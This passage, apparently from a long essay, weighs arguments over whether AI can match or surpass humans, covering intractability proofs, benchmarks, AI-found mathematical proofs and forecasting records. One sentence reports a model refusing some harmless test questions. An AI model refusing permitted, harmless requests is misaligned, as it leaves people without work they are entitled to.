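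The proof relies on a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver receives strings of zeros and ones, each labeled 0 or 1, and must decide whether some short, fast program predicts every label correctly or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. In 2022 the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved that the puzzle is intractable, given standard assumptions about which problems computers can solve quickly.

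Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method that always worked. Anyone could use it to solve the puzzle by treating the strings as situations and the labels as behaviour. They would run the method several times, then test the resulting programs on new strings. If the best program clearly beat chance, the labels would be predictable. Otherwise, they would not be. But no fast method can solve the puzzle, so Dr. Ingenia cannot have a fast learning method that always works.

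Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that it is false and misleading to claim that human-level AI is inevitable. They argue that any system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that looks human in easy tests but goes wrong in an enormous number of other situations. They say the same of AI versions of major abilities such as language and reasoning. They write that someone who finds an AI very human-like is "not testing it critically enough".

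### Guerzhoy's reply

The computer scientist Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found that van Rooij and colleagues describe the problem of learning from human behaviour, but their proof addresses a broader one. In the proof, the learning method must work on any data a computer could quickly generate, including data that has nothing to do with people. The proof therefore shows that no fast method can learn everything, which computer scientists already believed, but not that no fast method can learn human behaviour.

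Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour in the proof with ImageNet, a well-known collection of labelled photographs. The proof would then "prove" that no fast method can learn to classify the photographs, but neural networks learned to do this in 2012. It would also "prove" that no fast method can learn to tell whether a picture is mostly light or mostly dark, a trivial task.

Human behaviour also has a lot of structure. Chess players make legal moves, and people mostly write grammatical sentences. Data that nobody can learn from, such as the output of a cryptographic function, tends to look quite different. Programmers design these functions so that nobody can work backwards from the output to the input.

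Computer scientists have long known that a problem can be hard in general but manageable in practice. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) describes a 1992 result by Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest about a network with only two middle units and one output unit. They proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether any choice of connection strengths would make the network classify every example correctly. A fast method for this problem would therefore give fast methods for thousands of other problems for which none is known. Engineers nevertheless train networks with billions of connections every day. They don't demand perfection on every possible set of examples, and they usually give a network more units than it needs.

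Van Rooij and colleagues call their result a lower bound because real engineers have worse data than Dr. Ingenia. Guerzhoy answers that they made her task easier in some ways but may have made it harder in another, by requiring a method that works on arbitrary data. To repair the proof, somebody would have to define human-like behaviour mathematically and show that it is hard to learn, while accounting for the fact that every learning method suits some kinds of data better than others. One might try to use people's ability to follow any set of instructions, including instructions for making secret codes. But people's memories are small, and when they do such work on paper, the intermediate steps could become part of the training data. Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has proved human behaviour to be unlearnable.

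His objection seems decisive against the proof as it stands. Chatbots also give reason to doubt the proof, because they appear to meet the theorem's own low standard. Of all possible strings of letters, almost none is a sensible answer to "How was your holiday?", yet chatbots give one nearly every time. They also do far better than chance with long and complicated questions. Van Rooij and colleagues maintain that existing systems fail even this standard, because success in simple situations does not extend to complex ones. No test can refute a claim about how difficulty increases as problems grow without limit. But for the same reason, nobody can use such a claim to predict what engineers will manage in the next few decades without also calculating how much work a problem of realistic size would take.

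Even a sound version of the theorem would have limited bearing on superhuman AI. It concerns machines that behave like people, so it would not cover a chess program that plays moves no person would consider. It also concerns learning from examples of behaviour, so it would not apply to copying a brain from a scan.

The debate has changed little since. The journal that published the theorem also published Guerzhoy's reply in 2026. That June, van Rooij and Guest restated their result in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* without addressing his objection in the body of the article. In Radboud University's *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, van Rooij says that companies "won't even be able to get close" to human-level cognition, however many resources they use.

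Guerzhoy also argues from natural history. Physical processes on Earth produced creatures that use language. If producing such creatures is intractable for any physical process, then either the standard assumptions about hard problems are wrong or an almost impossibly unlikely event took place. He thinks it would be more reasonable to question the assumptions, which nobody has proved. But a simpler explanation, consistent with his own reply to the theorem, is that the problem evolution solved may not be one of the hard ones. Evolution also did not learn from examples of human behaviour, so its success cannot show whether that kind of learning works.

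### Predicting failure

Guest compares AI models to tide tables, which people used long before anyone could explain the tides. She means that a model that predicts what people do does not explain why they do it. This is a good objection to psychologists who treat a chatbot as a theory of the mind. But a sailor who needs to know when the water will be high can use the table to get into harbour without knowing about the moon's gravity.

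His ignorance becomes a problem when conditions change. If engineers dredge the harbour or build a long sea wall, the old table may be wrong, and he may not know until his boat runs aground. Someone who understood the principles could have calculated the new tides in advance. The network that learned to associate pneumonia with a metal token had the same weakness. It could do well on X-rays from hospitals that used the token and badly elsewhere, and its score at the first hospital would not have shown this.

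Engineers can reduce this risk by testing a network in many conditions and retraining it on the cases it gets wrong. This often works, as it did for the pictures of cats with elephant skin. It is less reassuring when the first failure could do great harm, which is why Yudkowsky and Soares think it would be an extremely bad idea to turn something like ChatGPT into a superintelligence. They believe such a machine could well be more capable than people, and that its makers would not know what it would do.

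Even the taxi network will make mistakes if drivers charge double after midnight and it was trained only on daytime receipts. Anyone who looks at its two connection strengths can see that the hour doesn't affect its estimate. If the network had a few hundred billion strengths, an engineer would probably have to test it on a midnight trip to find the problem, and she would first have to think of testing that case.

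## Whether "smarter than humans" can be measured, and where AI stands

Nobody can determine a large network's abilities by inspecting its connection strengths, so any claim that AI has or hasn't surpassed people has to rely on tests. Kelly argued in 2017 that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase because intelligence has many dimensions. He pointed out that scientists have no good way to tell whether a cucumber is more complex than a Boeing 747, and he expected the same trouble with minds. If a machine solved a problem that people had failed to solve, he would call it different from us rather than smarter.

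### The centre fielder

Felten's comparison with baseball, on the Princeton CITP blog, answers this. A centre fielder has to run, throw, tell balls from strikes, hit accurately and hit hard, and those in the major leagues beat Felten at every one of these separate skills. His idea amounts to a definition:

*A is smarter than B if A is at least as good as B at every ability, and better at one or more.*

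Suppose a person and two machines get these marks out of 100 for three abilities:

| | Proving theorems | Writing | Reading pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 60 | 50 | 70 |
| Machine X | 80 | 55 | 70 |
| Machine Y | 95 | 60 | 50 |

Machine X is smarter than the person by this definition. It scores higher on two abilities and ties on the third, so no choice of weights can put the person ahead. Machine Y is better at two abilities and worse at one, so the definition does not rank it against the person. Someone has to choose weights to rank them. If all three abilities count equally, Machine Y averages 68 and the person 60. If reading pictures counts for 60 per cent and the others for 20 per cent each, the person scores 64 and Machine Y 61.

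Kelly is right about cases like Machine Y, where sensible people can weight the abilities differently and get different winners. But Machine X shows that some comparisons are meaningful even when there are many dimensions. The definition only requires knowing who is better at each ability, so we don't need a common scale for weighing marks in writing against marks in proving theorems.

However, the definition is too strict for everyday use. By this standard people are not smarter than Kelly's squirrels, which are better than us at remembering where they left their acorns. Most of us would still say that we are smarter, since only a very odd weighting of tasks would put the squirrel ahead. This is why the prediction of superhuman AI covers "nearly all" intellectual tasks. Deciding what counts as a separate task and how many exceptions to allow is partly arbitrary, but the phrase still has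 meaning, just as some summers are plainly bad even though nobody can say exactly how many wet days make a bad summer.

A reader of Felten's post raised a better objection. Baseball coaches know which skills a centre fielder needs, but psychologists may not know all the skills that make up intelligence. A tester with an incomplete list can find that a machine is worse than people at something, but can't be sure that it is at least as good at everything.

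### Strange intelligence

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) have since made a more careful case for Kelly's side in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. They see no natural way to weight the many possible goals and environments, so one formula might give a system an intelligence of 3.56 and an equally plausible formula might give a very different figure. People would also do badly across most of these goals and environments. For example, we can't sense electric fields in water, work out a hundred digits of pi in our heads, or echolocate as well as dolphins.

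This is a good argument against a single scale for all possible minds. It is weaker against the prediction that AI will surpass people, because that prediction is only about the things people do. For example, a machine doesn't need to navigate like a dolphin to replace an accountant.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", far better than us at some tasks and worse at others that we find trivial. A difference in design is a reason to expect a different pattern of strengths, but not to expect AI to stay below the human level at any task. It therefore doesn't support their further expectation that people will keep some advantages for as long as machines and brains work differently. If Machine Y gained 25 marks at reading pictures, its profile would still look strange, but it would score higher than the person in every column.

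Chilson and Schwitzgebel's advice on testing is more convincing. Researchers can make an image network mislabel a photograph by altering it too slightly for any person to notice. Critics conclude that the network understands nothing, since no human would confuse a strawberry with a toy poodle. But people fall for optical illusions, and nobody thinks this proves we lack intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel give enthusiasts the same warning, because a person with a high IQ score may tend to be good at other things too, but a machine with the same score may not be.

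### Whether AI's abilities rise together

Researchers can check whether one score is a good guide to other abilities. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Statisticians can calculate the single number for each person that best accounts for the differences in scores across a set of tests. This number typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variation.

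For AI models the figure is usually higher. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) gathered scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. Among the 19 with results on all five main tests of knowledge, science, mathematics and programming, one number accounted for 90 per cent of the variation. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75 per cent for 156 models on ten tests. A 2024 study by Ilić and Gignac, reviewed in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), found about 66 per cent. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) also found a single general factor, but it did not fully explain the scores. After allowing for that factor, models that were better at common sense tended to be worse at factual accuracy. A 2023 study of 29 models found three factors, for reasoning,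 comprehension and basic language modelling.

These results count against the idea that a machine's abilities are unrelated, but part of the pattern comes from comparing models of different ages. Recent models beat old ones at nearly everything, so their scores would rise together even if the abilities were unrelated, just as taller schoolchildren read better than shorter ones because they tend to be older. When Krakauer separated the models by period, the figure on a set of four tests fell from 92 per cent for models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64 per cent for the period after models trained to reason at length appeared. The later group contained only four models, so the fall may be due to chance.

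The common factor also doesn't measure how machines compare with people. An AI model that is better than other models at mathematics is probably better than them at programming too, but all of them may still be worse than a child at counting the keys on a ring.

### General and specialised minds

Kelly also held that a mind built to do everything must lose to specialists. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, defend a similar view in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They say that even human intelligence is not general, because evolution fitted us for a narrow range of tasks, and that we cannot see our own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the greatest chess player ever, is good only compared with other people, since an ordinary computer can run a program that plays far better.

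They base part of their case on the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which implies that no learning method is best for every possible problem. A method that looks for patterns, for example, does well only on problems that have them. They add that someone with a fixed budget will usually get better results by spending it all on one task. Their main example is AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes. They doubt that a machine built to fold both proteins and laundry would match specialists at either.

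LeCun had already said on a podcast that general intelligence was "complete BS", and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied publicly in December 2025. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Hassabis accused him of confusing general with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree. By "general" he meant that a system could in theory learn anything a computer can compute, given enough time, memory and data. He thought brains and large AI models both come close to this. He also said that human brains evolved for hunting and gathering, so he found it more remarkable that people invented chess and jumbo jets than that they play chess imperfectly.

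Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people never have unlimited time or memory, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. That is true, but Hassabis had not denied it. The two sides mostly disagree about which of these facts should decide whether human intelligence is called "general". Neither thought in early 2026 that AI had reached the human level. In January, Hassabis said current systems were "nowhere near" it, as Fortune (2026) reported from Davos. Goldfeder and colleagues still want researchers to aim for AI that can learn to exceed people at any task people can do, and to measure it by how fast it learns.

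The No Free Lunch theorem does little to support Kelly's argument, because it covers every possible problem, including hopeless ones such as predicting a fair coin. The tasks people care about have much in common. A lawyer, a chemist and a programmer all have to read carefully and notice contradictions, so a system that learns these skills for one job can use them in the others. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on related tasks can help but note that it sometimes makes a system worse.

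The budget argument is sound if the budgets are equal, but companies usually spend far more on a general model than most developers of specialised models could raise. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a general-purpose model released in September 2026, lists 98 per cent on the hardest level of the mathematics test FrontierMath, 100 per cent on the cybersecurity test ExploitBench and 99.9 per cent on a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. Such a model is nothing like Kelly's Swiss army knife, because a specialised model has almost no room to do better on the same tests.

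A general system, unlike a Swiss army knife, can also make its own specialised tools. When researchers let GPT-6 Astra write and run programs while it played one of the puzzle games, a maze with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict the guards' patrols. Kelly may still be right that the best tool for any one job will be a specialised one, but if a general system can build that tool when it needs it, the trade-off hardly limits what the system can do.

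### Proofs that nobody had found

The strongest evidence that AI has surpassed people at something important comes from mathematics. Open problems are an unusually good test because the best people in the field have already tried them, often for decades, and the AI can't have memorised an answer that didn't exist.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 mathematical results. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson called that day one of the biggest in mathematical history. The results included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Many practical problems, such as dividing a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them, are too hard to solve exactly, so programmers settle for approximate answers. The conjecture implies that for a family of such problems, improving even slightly on a standard approximation method is as hard as some of the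 hardest problems in computing. According to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026), three computer scientists who had heard rumours of the proof hurried to publish a milestone result of their own.

On November 20, Levent Alpöge announced that he had used Anthropic's models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, an extension of Bernhard Riemann's 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Aaronson reported in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the proof fills 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved Valiant's conjecture, which computer scientists have regarded since the 1970s as a warm-up for the P versus NP problem. The two proofs give slightly different bounds, as Aaronson explains in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*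 (2026).

The next day OpenAI settled how fast a computer can multiply two square tables of numbers. The method taught in schools takes about n³ steps for tables with n rows. In October OpenAI had found a method that takes roughly n^(9/4) steps, and it now proved that no method can have a lower power. Ignoring constant factors, the new method takes about a billion steps for tables with 10,000 rows, compared with a trillion for the school method. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, was more surprised by the proof of the limit than by the method, because he had expected such a proof to be almost as hard as P versus NP, which was still unsolved.

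No human mathematician has a comparable record, so AI now exceeds the best people at proving precisely stated theorems, though not at everything mathematicians do. Aaronson quotes Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards the Unique Games Conjecture for many years, complaining that the paper was "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help". People had also chosen the famous problems, so Hassabis could still say that inventing chess is a different achievement from winning at it.

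But the proofs do show a kind of invention. Moshkovitz said that the Unique Games proof relies on a completely new and bizarre code, and called it "some alien craziness". The solutions in *TasteVal* contained nothing so new. The new proof fits well with Kelly's phrase "artificial aliens" and his claim that such minds would solve problems we can't. It is harder to accept his conclusion that these minds are therefore not smarter than us at mathematics.

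### Games without instructions

LeCun has offered a different test. According to The Decoder, he thinks intelligence shows in solving new problems without prior training, not in accumulated knowledge, so he does not consider current language models intelligent. The ARC Prize Foundation built ARC-AGI-3 to measure a similar ability. The player enters an unfamiliar computer game with no instructions and has to discover the controls, rules and goal by trying things.

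People can solve all the games. When the test came out in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.50 per cent, according to Buntz (2026) in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7%*. Two newer models scored 0.43 and 0.18 per cent that spring, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-5.6 Sol later reached 7.8 per cent on the official setup, according to The Decoder, and in September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 70.3 per cent in November, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Claude Fable 5.2 scored higher, at 79 per cent, according to Mowshowitz (November 2026) in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

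All these scores come from a standard setup, in which a model keeps only its written notes from one move to the next. With software from OpenAI that also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticised OpenAI for announcing an "AGI era" based on the higher figure. The standard setup is fairer for comparing models from different companies, but the higher figure seems fairer for comparing a model with a person, since people can remember their thoughts between moves.

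ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also compares how many moves people and the model needed. About 500 members of the public had played the games, and the human benchmark for each level was the median number of moves among those who finished it. With its hidden reasoning preserved, the model used fewer moves than the benchmark on 96 per cent of the levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to need fewer moves even after machines learned to finish the games. The model was much more expensive, though, with the run that scored 99.9 per cent costing nearly $19,000, while people received about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed.

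This result is hard to reconcile with LeCun's view, because the model learned unfamiliar games from less experience than a typical player. But the players were ordinary people, so the comparison cannot show that AI beats the best humans. ARC Prize does not call the model an AGI, which it defines as a system that can learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. The games also have fixed rules and clear endings, unlike much of life.

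### Easy questions

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) studied what AI gets wrong by testing 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The Kelly cited here is Oran Kelly of Google DeepMind, who is not the Kelly mentioned earlier and does not support the cargo-cult objection.

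The best five models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try. The researchers also applied a harder standard. They had written the questions in groups of four close variants, and a model passed a group only if it answered all four correctly on four tries each, sixteen correct answers in all. On this standard the best five averaged 86 per cent, and GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 92 per cent. Claude Opus 5.5 had answered 91 per cent of the questions correctly on single tries but passed only 63 per cent of the groups, partly because it refused some harmless questions.

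Small error rates become large ones over long runs. If GPT-6.2 Astra's mistakes had been random, it would have passed only about 70 per cent of the groups. It did better because it nearly always failed on the same few questions. Engineers can plan around a predictable fault more easily than an unpredictable one, provided they know which questions cause it.

Human raters answered 90.8 per cent of the final questions correctly, fewer than the best models did on a single try, so the study doesn't support the conclusion that people are more reliable than machines at simple things. The selection favoured people, since the researchers kept only questions that at least one AI model had got wrong and at least three of four raters had got right. Nobody asked the raters for sixteen right answers in a row, but if their mistakes fell at random, they would manage it about a fifth of the time. They also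 made some mistakes that critics consider typical of AI. Asked about an event that never happened, three of the four raters named a real treaty.

People and AI models find different things hard, which is what Chilson and Schwitzgebel mean by strange intelligence. Across 19 kinds of question, the ones that gave people the most trouble tended to give the models the least. People were worst at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. The models were weak at counting objects and reading text in pictures, which people found very easy. The researchers who chose these questions were looking for ones that models fail, so the pattern may be weaker in everyday work.

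About 73 per cent of the models' wrong answers came from misreading a picture. The models misjudged positions and directions, miscounted, and overlooked partly hidden objects. Thinking for longer hardly helped with vision. When Gemini 4 Carbon switched from low to high effort, its score on the sixteen-in-a-row standard rose from 55 to 98 per cent for mathematics and symbols, but only from 67 to 70 per cent for vision. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 questions about pictures, also found consistent weaknesses on visual tasks that people do easily.

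An AI's mistakes in counting objects don't cast doubt on a proof that a computer has checked, but they matter in jobs that require good eyesight. A machine that overlooks a key under other keys might also overlook a swab under other swabs after an operation, even if it is good at algebra.

### Physical tasks

Movement has been harder to automate than mathematics. Goldfeder and colleagues cite Moravec's paradox, the observation that computers do poorly at things we find easy, such as walking, and well at things we find hard, such as chess. Our movements feel effortless because evolution refined them over a very long time, but they require a great deal of computation. In February 2026, Chilson and Schwitzgebel listed manual dexterity among AI's remaining weaknesses, and Kevin Kelly wrote that AI was not ready to run a household robot.

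The prediction of superhuman AI is about intellectual tasks, so clumsy robots do not refute it. But intellectual tasks are not always easy to separate from physical ones. A surgeon's judgment depends partly on what her hands feel, and a chemist may notice that something has gone wrong only because a mixture is harder to stir than usual.

### What AI has surpassed

People who disagree about whether AI has surpassed us may simply have different achievements in mind.

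| What "surpass" could mean | Has it happened by December 2026? | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Beating the best people at an important intellectual task | Yes | Proofs of conjectures that had defeated mathematicians for decades |
| Beating a typical person at learning unfamiliar puzzle games | Yes, if the model keeps its hidden reasoning | Fewer moves than the median player on 96 per cent of ARC-AGI-3 levels |
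| Beating a typical person at easy questions | Yes for the best models on single tries, unknown for long runs | The human raters in *Humanity's First Exam* |
| Learning any skill as efficiently as a person, which is ARC Prize's definition of AGI | Not shown | Success only in games with fixed rules |
| Beating the best people at nearly all intellectual tasks, which is superhuman AI | Not shown | Strong results on some tasks, with few comparisons against the best people on the rest |
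| Being at least as good as people at every ability, which is Felten's standard | No | Errors in reading pictures, and poor manual dexterity |

AI could become superhuman without ever meeting Felten's standard, because outperforming humans at "nearly all" intellectual tasks allows a few exceptions. If misreading pictures were AI's only remaining weakness, whether it counted as superhuman would depend on how many intellectual tasks require reading pictures accurately.

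But AI has other weaknesses. In spring 2026 the best research agent usually completed most of the steps in a project but rarely all of them. Kevin Kelly also complains that chatbots do not learn from being corrected, an ability that almost every job requires. Newer models may have improved at both. A larger problem is that researchers have mostly tested AI on tasks with answers they can check quickly. None of the tests described above compares AI with the best teachers, judges or managers, whose work can take years to evaluate.

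## Whether the forecasts resemble waiting for cargo

Kelly suggested that believers in superhuman AI might keep expecting it for decades, even if it didn't arrive. Anyone can check this claim about forecasters' behavior against the dated predictions that AI researchers have published since the 1950s.

### Early forecasts that failed

Some of the founders of AI research made forecasts that were badly wrong. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had written some of the first AI programs, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. Simon wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1967 Marvin Minsky expected researchers to largely solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation.

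All these forecasts missed their dates, but some of the predicted events happened later. A computer beat the chess champion in 1997, 29 years after Simon and Newell's deadline, and AI has now proved important theorems too. Simon's forecast about all human work was much further off, since machines were still far from being able to do it all in 1985. A missed date shows that the forecaster was overconfident, but what he predicted may still happen.

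### The Maes-Garreau law

Ten years before he mentioned cargo cults, Kelly suggested in The Technium's *The Maes-Garreau Point* (2007) that people date their predictions to suit their hopes. He credited the idea to Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab. Some of her colleagues hoped to escape death by moving their minds into computers. In a 1993 talk, Maes compared the years in which such people expected this to become possible with the years in which they would turn seventy. According to Brooks, who summarized the talk in a book, the years matched for everyone. The journalist Joel Garreau noticed a similar hope about other technologies. Kelly's "Maes-Garreau law" is that most of the favourable predictions people make about technology are for dates within their own lifetimes.

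Kelly's evidence was thin. Maes had not written up her talk or kept the data, so Kelly and a helper collected all the predictions of the singularity they could find. Half of the predicted dates fell within the forecaster's lifetime, assuming that everyone lives to 100. Half is not "most", and the assumption is generous because few people live that long. Kelly also admitted that he had not checked many predictions about other technologies. He offered an innocent explanation too, that people find it hard to imagine the world after their own death and so tend to predict things that will happen before it.

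Predictions can also fit the law very easily. If a woman of 30 expects to live to 80, anything good she predicts within the next fifty years fits it, whatever her reasons. A better test is whether older people predict shorter waits. If everyone expected AI to arrive just before their own eightieth birthday, a person of 30 would predict a wait of nearly fifty years and a person of 70 a wait of nearly ten. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports a correlation of −0.017 between age and predicted wait in a collection of published forecasts. A correlation of −1 would mean that the wait shrinks in perfect step with age, and 0 would mean no such relationship, so the forecasters' ages were almost unrelated to the waits they predicted.

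A simple count also gives little reason to think that a wish for immortality explains most forecasts of AI. Of 65 predictions in the same collection, 31 fell before the forecaster would have turned 80 and 34 fell after. The count is slightly biased against Kelly's explanation, because it includes some forecasters of unknown age whose predicted dates were so distant that they would obviously be dead by then.

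### Always about twenty years away

The collection came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, a group that studies the risks of advanced AI. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) used it to examine 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. They had to reduce each prediction to a single date, although many forecasters had been vague. *AI timeline predictions*, a blog post about the same data, concedes that there must be some bias.

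Armstrong and Sotala found that forecasters disagreed considerably. Both experts and non-experts most often expected AI in 15 to 25 years, and new predictions looked much like old ones that had failed. This is the best evidence for the waiting form of the objection. If people in every decade say that AI is about twenty years away, they may be expressing a feeling about the future rather than a calculation.

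*AI timeline predictions* describes a cynical explanation for such dates. Twenty or thirty years is soon enough for people to care, so the forecaster gets credit for raising the subject, but late enough for the forecaster to have retired by the time the prediction fails. This is hard to reconcile with Kelly's law, according to which forecasters want to be around for the event.

Grace (2016) reported in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that a spreadsheet mistake had produced the study's finding that experts and non-experts gave the same answers, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed with her. The sample is also a problem because, as MIRI points out, people who thought AI was imminent were probably more likely to publish a prediction than people who thought it was remote.

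Surveys include some people who would not otherwise have published a prediction. When Donald Michie surveyed computer scientists in the early 1970s, most of them did not expect human-level AI by 2014, and they were right. Armstrong and Sotala seem to have counted his whole survey as one prediction. A 2005 survey at three technology conferences found a median date of 2085 for a machine equivalent to the human brain, even though MIRI thought the participants were unusually enthusiastic about AI. So the rule that AI is always twenty years away describes people who make public predictions better than the field as a whole.

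A forecast can be reasonable even if the predicted wait never gets shorter. An angler who gets a bite once an hour on average should expect to wait another hour, however long he has already waited. But if he fishes all day without a bite, he should begin to doubt that rate. Forecasters who saw Simon's deadline pass in 1985 had a similar reason to doubt whatever method had produced it.

### How to tell a forecast from a faith

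A forecast should name something people can measure and imply results they can check before the final date. The forecaster should revise it if those results don't occur. Simon's 1965 forecast gave a date but no way to tell in 1975 whether machines were on track to meet it.

Revising the predicted date does not by itself distinguish a forecast from waiting for cargo. Followers of cargo movements also responded to failure, usually by looking for an error in the ritual, but they kept the belief behind it. A forecaster should be able to say which results would move the date later and which earlier.

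Sceptics make predictions too. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) includes two critics of AI, Hubert Dreyfus and John Searle, among its five case studies. Kelly does poorly by the standard he sets for others. In 2017 he called a singularity highly unlikely but gave no probability, no date and no list of abilities that machines would still lack in ten years, so it is hard to say what would have proved him wrong.

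Brooks does much better, because in January 2018 he published a table of dated predictions on subjects such as driverless taxis in Greenwich Village, and he has since marked them in public. In *Predictions Scorecard*, he predicts that each event will happen by a certain date, no earlier than a certain date, or not in his lifetime, which he takes to end with 2049. If a machine does one of these things before the earliest date he allowed, everyone can see that he was wrong.

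### How long a task AI can finish

Kelly made one claim in 2017 that people can now test. He said that nothing showed AI's abilities growing exponentially, and that only the resources going into AI were. The best evidence against this claim comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

METR measures an AI model's "time horizon". Its researchers collect tasks, mostly in software, and find out how long skilled people take to do each one. They then give the same tasks to the model and see how its success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. For example, a model that completes nearly all the ten-minute tasks, half the five-hour tasks and hardly any of the forty-hour ones has a time horizon of five hours, even if it needs only ten minutes to do a five-hour task.

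In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November 2026 that it had reached 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold in a year. Between 2019 and 2025 they had doubled a little less than twice a year, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), so the exponential growth had sped up.

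Kelly's claim is therefore out of date, at least for software, though he could not have known this in 2017, before the trend began. He can still object that task length does not measure intelligence, and that a model with twice the horizon is not twice as clever. The objection is fair, because whether something grows exponentially can depend on the unit. Each one-point increase in earthquake magnitude means about 32 times as much energy, so a series of earthquakes that grew steadily in magnitude would grow exponentially in energy.

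The measurements are also very uncertain. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who has since joined METR, predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By early March, METR had estimated a new model's horizon at about 12 hours, and she said her forecast was much too low. But the plausible range for that model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few long tasks and had often guessed how long people would need for them. The November figure of 27 hours is close to her original prediction. The tasks have changed, so this doesn't prove her first forecast right, but it does show how risky it is to draw strong conclusions from one new measurement.

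A more serious weakness is that a computer can check the answers to most of the tasks. Companies can train models on such tasks by rewarding correct answers, which is much harder when nobody agrees on what is correct. METR therefore added some tasks that require judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

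People often use the graph to predict what AI will do in an office. The technology writer Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared such extrapolations with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. He used a stricter standard, the length of task that AI completes 80 per cent of the time. One extrapolation put that length at 26.7 hours in September 2026, which was 133 times OpenAI's own estimate (about twelve minutes) and 177 times Google's (about nine minutes).

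Some of this gap comes from the extrapolation. METR reported no more than 27 hours at the easier standard of 50 per cent, and when Naam used the same models on both sides of the comparison, the ratios fell to 33 and 41. Some of the real tasks may also have been impossible for anyone, as Naam discusses. But a gap of more than thirtyfold is still too large to ignore. A programmer at a company has to deal with vague instructions, old code and colleagues who change their minds, and a test with a checkable answer leaves most of this out.

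### Whether progress is speeding up

Google's own figures are less dramatic than METR's. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) stated that the company had seen no significant acceleration in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Google's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. The new model scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and a larger organisational effort.

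The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. A steady rise on Google's index could correspond to a steady doubling of METR's horizons, just as a steady rise in an earthquake's magnitude corresponds to exponential growth in its energy. The results do conflict about whether the doubling is getting faster. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* suggests a partial explanation. It found acceleration on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers, and warned that other abilities might not have sped up.

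A month later, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He meant that AI systems help scientists design, train and debug the next ones. His claim is compatible with the October report if each improvement is harder to find than the last, because help from AI might then be keeping progress steady. He was also promoting his company's products, and an interview remark is weaker evidence than an index the company has tracked over time.

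### A forecast that changed in November 2026

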